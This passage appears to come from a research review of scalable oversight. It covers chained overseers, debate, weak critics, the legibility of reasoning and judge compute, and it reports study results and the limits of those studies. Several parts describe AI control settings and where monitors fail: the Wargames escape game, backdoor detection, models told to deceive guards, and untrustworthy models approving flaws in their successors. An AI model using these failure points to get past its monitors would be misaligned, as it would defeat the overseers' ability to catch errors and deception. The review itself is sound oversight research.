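A developer could avoid a thousandfold gap by checking a series of models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before. Once an overseer has approved a model, that model helps to check the next. At the Hex exchange rate, each check takes 15 times as much inference compute as the work being checked, whereas a single check across the whole gap would take 3,375 times as much. If each model has only twice the training compute of the one before, each check takes about 2.3 times as much inference compute as the work being checked.

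Smaller gaps between overseer and overseen model mean more steps, and each step can fail. If every check has a 5% chance of approving an untrustworthy model, three checks all succeed 86% of the time and ten all succeed 60% of the time. For ten small steps to be as safe as three larger ones, the chance of failure per step must fall to about 1.5%. A drop like this is plausible because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which oversight worked better when the gap was smaller.

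Failures may not be independent, though. An untrustworthy model that passes one check becomes part of the next overseer and may approve the same flaw in its successor. Leike and colleagues compare a successful series of checks to a mathematical proof by induction, but they leave open whether small mistakes grow or disappear from one stage to the next.

Distillation adds another risk, because a model trained to imitate a team of copies might behave differently on questions outside its training, even if the team's own answers are trustworthy. One commenter on Christiano's essay thinks the hardest part of the approach is making this step safe.

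A small increase in training compute can also produce a large increase in ability. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, one attempt by a model that got 95% of steps right had about the same chance of success as 220 attempts by a model that got 90% right. Developers would therefore need to measure the gap in ability between the two models on the tasks they want to oversee, with the search budgets both models will use in practice.

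Leike and colleagues suggest reducing accumulated errors by using groups of agents and training some to look for the others' mistakes. This works best if the agents differ enough to notice one another's errors.

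## What experiments on weaker overseers have found

Most experiments on weaker overseers vary how able the overseer is and leave its inference compute fixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and an opponent, which tries to get away with it. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H:

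Chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the guard wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the guard wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating stays on a low plateau. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then stays on a high plateau. Results from a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 and the first to reach 21 wins, roughly fit this pattern. If extra inference compute acts like extra ability, it would help an overseer only between the plateaus, but Engels and colleagues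 didn't test that.

The main experiments used 14 models and four games.

| Game | The guard's task | Guard's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
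| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest guards only about half the time, and the 10% figure comes from extending the fitted lines. The debate result is also less encouraging than it looks, because a judge picking sides at random would be right 50% of the time.

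The slopes are better supported, but they too have a problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout. A more capable judge may therefore have done better because it already knew more of the answers, without being any better at assessing arguments. As for computation, Engels and colleagues always had the inspector in Backdoor Code give five verdicts and take the majority, and didn't test other numbers.

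They also calculate when a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model, beats a single check. This depends mostly on which role has the advantage in the game. Suppose the first overseer and the final model are 400 points apart in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the overseer's role has a 400-point advantage between equally able models, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time. If neither role has an advantage, a single check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%, because each check in the chain is more likely to fail than succeed. Using the slopes of rating against general ability measured in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of checks grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two checks are best over a middle range of gaps, and one is best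 when the gap is large.

### Weak judges of debates

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text a question was about, but helped less when they could see it. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem, and found smaller gains. When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, debate had no consistent advantage over hearing that model alone. Recchia and colleagues add that Kenton's judges did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right.

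*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation based on five newer pairs of models. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers.

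| Task | Stronger model and share it solves alone | Judge and share it solves alone | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b, 68% | gpt-oss-20b, 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14.0 points |
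| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't predict which pairs benefited. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three pairs that benefited, and about equally good in the other two. This fits the theory, in which a single check helps only if it is more accurate than the judge's own opinion. Several independent critics about as accurate as the judge might still have helped, but the experiment used only one.

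Judges also had to check what the critic wrote. When the gpt-oss-20b judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The data can't establish which condition matters more, because there are only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

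One independent critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate. The judge's computation stayed fixed while the length of the debate varied. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference where debate had helped, and 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser that argued for its own answer was still less effective than debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) likewise found no significant difference between debates of two and four turns. The judge was GPT-4o-mini and the questions were 100 grade-school mathematics problems, so the first exchange may have left little to settle. In the original theory of debate, extra rounds matter for much harder problems.

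They also argue that a judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have been over 90% accurate while providing no oversight. They instead measure how much a model gains by being truthful. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Debate did best on this measure, while a judge who questioned a single adviser did worse than one who got no help.

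### Weak critics of strong models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The comment only had to point the strong model in a useful direction, for example by noting that the answer had missed a condition. The weak model did not have to judge whether the answer was correct.

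With Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion weights) as the critic of Phi-4 (14 billion), accuracy on a test of following precise instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With Qwen3-1.7B as the critic of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Jin and colleagues also report that 16 rounds of answer, criticism and revision gave higher coverage than 16 plain answers. But the strong model writes twice in each round, once to answer and once to revise. With the same number of strong-model answers, criticism still gave higher coverage on instructions, where two rounds reached 79.7% and four plain answers reached 72.3%. On the mathematics problems, plain answers did as well or better at every budget that allows the comparison. On the science questions, criticism did better only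 at the largest of these budgets.

The experiment has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critic, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. But the content of the criticism did matter. Reusing a comment that had earlier turned a wrong science answer into a right one gave 92.4% coverage after 16 rounds. Reusing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one gave 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% from plain answers. Jin and colleagues didn't separately vary how much computation the critic used, for instance by letting it think longer or write several comments.

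The researchers then trained the strong models on the useful criticism. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% during training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3%. To decide which comments were useful, the researchers checked the revised answers against known answers. An overseer can't filter its comments this way on a problem nobody has solved.

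### Following a stronger model's reasoning

Many plans for oversight assume that a weaker model can read a stronger one's written reasoning and find the errors. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well weaker models can use such reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They then gave part of the reasoning to two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion weights, and asked them to finish the problem.

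More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, although the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 70% and ranked first, so a capable model can also be easy to follow. Useful reasoning was usually longer. One of the most useful models averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, about eight times as much for an overseer to read as the 686 averaged by the briefest model.

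In a second test, weak monitors judged whether the reasoning was correct. On mathematics, they did better with models whose reasoning had been more useful in the first test, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed errors, was 0.83 on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning when the researchers had inserted the errors, but 0.47 when the model had made them itself. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85. The models' own errors came from problems that most of the models got wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

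On logic puzzles, clearer reasoning reduced false alarms but didn't help monitors catch more errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models lack the facts needed to check such reasoning. If so, extra thinking would help those monitors little, for the same reason it didn't help models answer questions about obscure facts without a search tool. The small models could write up to 1,024 tokens to finish each problem, and the researchers didn't test other limits.

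### People checking a model's answers

Recchia and colleagues studied human overseers who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after questioning GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first didn't raise overall accuracy, but it did help people when the model was wrong.

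The second study comes close to varying how much computation an overseer uses, because it measured people's confidence in each GPT-4 answer before and after about 20 minutes of online research. Each of 106 people worked through 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

Doing research raised the average probability that people gave to the correct answer, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received research questions written by GPT-4. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have done as well. Some participants could take more than 20 minutes and earned $15 for each correct answer, but few took the extra time.

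Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group was small and wasn't randomly assigned. Still, the result suggests that an overseer might use its time better by working independently before it sees the answer, since research that starts from the model's claim isn't a fully independent check of it.

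Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than either the model alone or people without help. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. They may also have talked longer about harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show that longer conversations made their answers worse.

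### Giving the overseer more computation

A few studies directly vary how much computation the judge uses. The largest, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), tested small models as judges of solutions by two other models, with 64,824 verdicts for each setting. It ran thirteen judges with two token limits, 10 for an immediate verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. Seven were more accurate with the higher limit and six less accurate. The table shows two of the four model families.

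| Judge | Accuracy with up to 10 tokens | Accuracy with up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

The weakest judges gained most, as the theory would predict where there is more room for improvement. But in these two families, no judge with the higher limit did as well as the next larger judge answering immediately, so raising the limit about 800-fold didn't make up for having a third to a half as many weights. In the one exception, from another family, Qwen2.5 1.5B with reasoning (79.9%) beat Qwen2.5 3B without it (77.7%).

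These judges had an easier job than a real overseer, because they were given the correct answer and had to decide whether a solution agreed with it. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges did better when they gave an immediate verdict, probably because they often only had to compare two numbers. On tests of general reasoning, 8 of the 13 did better with the higher limit. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 71% to 95% on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

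Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the opposite pattern in mathematics. They asked Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 8 billion weights to choose the better of two responses, with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps when the judge has to work something out, since these judges had to find errors for themselves.

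How well a judge has learned to reason may matter too. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) reports that judges' written reasoning wasn't good enough to improve their verdicts, especially in mathematics and code. These judges were from an earlier generation, and training may increase how much judges gain from long reasoning, as it did for models solving their own problems. In some subjects, comparing responses in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time, but ten responses require 45 comparisons instead of 10 ratings.

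More reasoning effort seems to add very little for judges that are already accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), raising effort from low to the default setting moved accuracy from 96.4% to 96.5%. On ambiguous cases, accuracy went from 64.5% to 64.2%, and a lack of room to improve can't explain that result. Perhaps the judges lacked what they needed to settle those cases.

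Adding votes didn't work much better. Laddha and colleagues formed juries of three from their five best judges, which raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts and then revised their own, accuracy fell in every configuration tested. Extra votes can help on some tasks, as they did in Iyengar's tests on GPQA.

### Where the theory fits poorly

In the simplest version of the theory, extra computation never makes decisions worse on average, ignoring the time and computing resources it uses. However, six of Laddha and colleagues' judges became less accurate with a higher limit, and people doing research became more confident in wrong answers. Miscalibration could explain both failures, but predicting them requires knowing how well calibrated the overseer is, which these studies mostly didn't set out to measure.

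The gpt-oss-20b judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic, so a developer who measured the two separately would overestimate what they could do together. The theory also leaves out this effect, because it treats an overseer's effort as independent of the help it receives.

All of these experiments need known answers to score the overseer, so they favour short questions with definite solutions. None of them covers a long report or a month of an agent's work. The gaps between the overseers and the models they oversee are also modest. Phi-4 has fewer than four times as many weights as its critic, and Engels and colleagues' estimates for wider gaps are extrapolations.

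Most of the stronger models also weren't deliberately deceptive. GPT-4's wrong answers were unintentional, and the proposers in the five debate pairs defended answers they had produced themselves. Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive the guard, but a model following such a prompt may behave differently from one that became deceptive through training. Recchia and colleagues warn that people often caught GPT-3.5's errors because it contradicted itself, so a more consistent model's errors might be harder to catch.

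None of these studies measures how much more computation an overseer needs as the gap between the models grows, which would require varying both on the same tasks. Laddha and colleagues come closest, but they tested only two token limits, and their judges were sometimes larger than the model they judged. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether more time or compute helps when the judge's first belief is wrong. An average over all cases can hide a failure in those cases, because an overseer that becomes more confident in every answer scores better if the stronger model is usually right.
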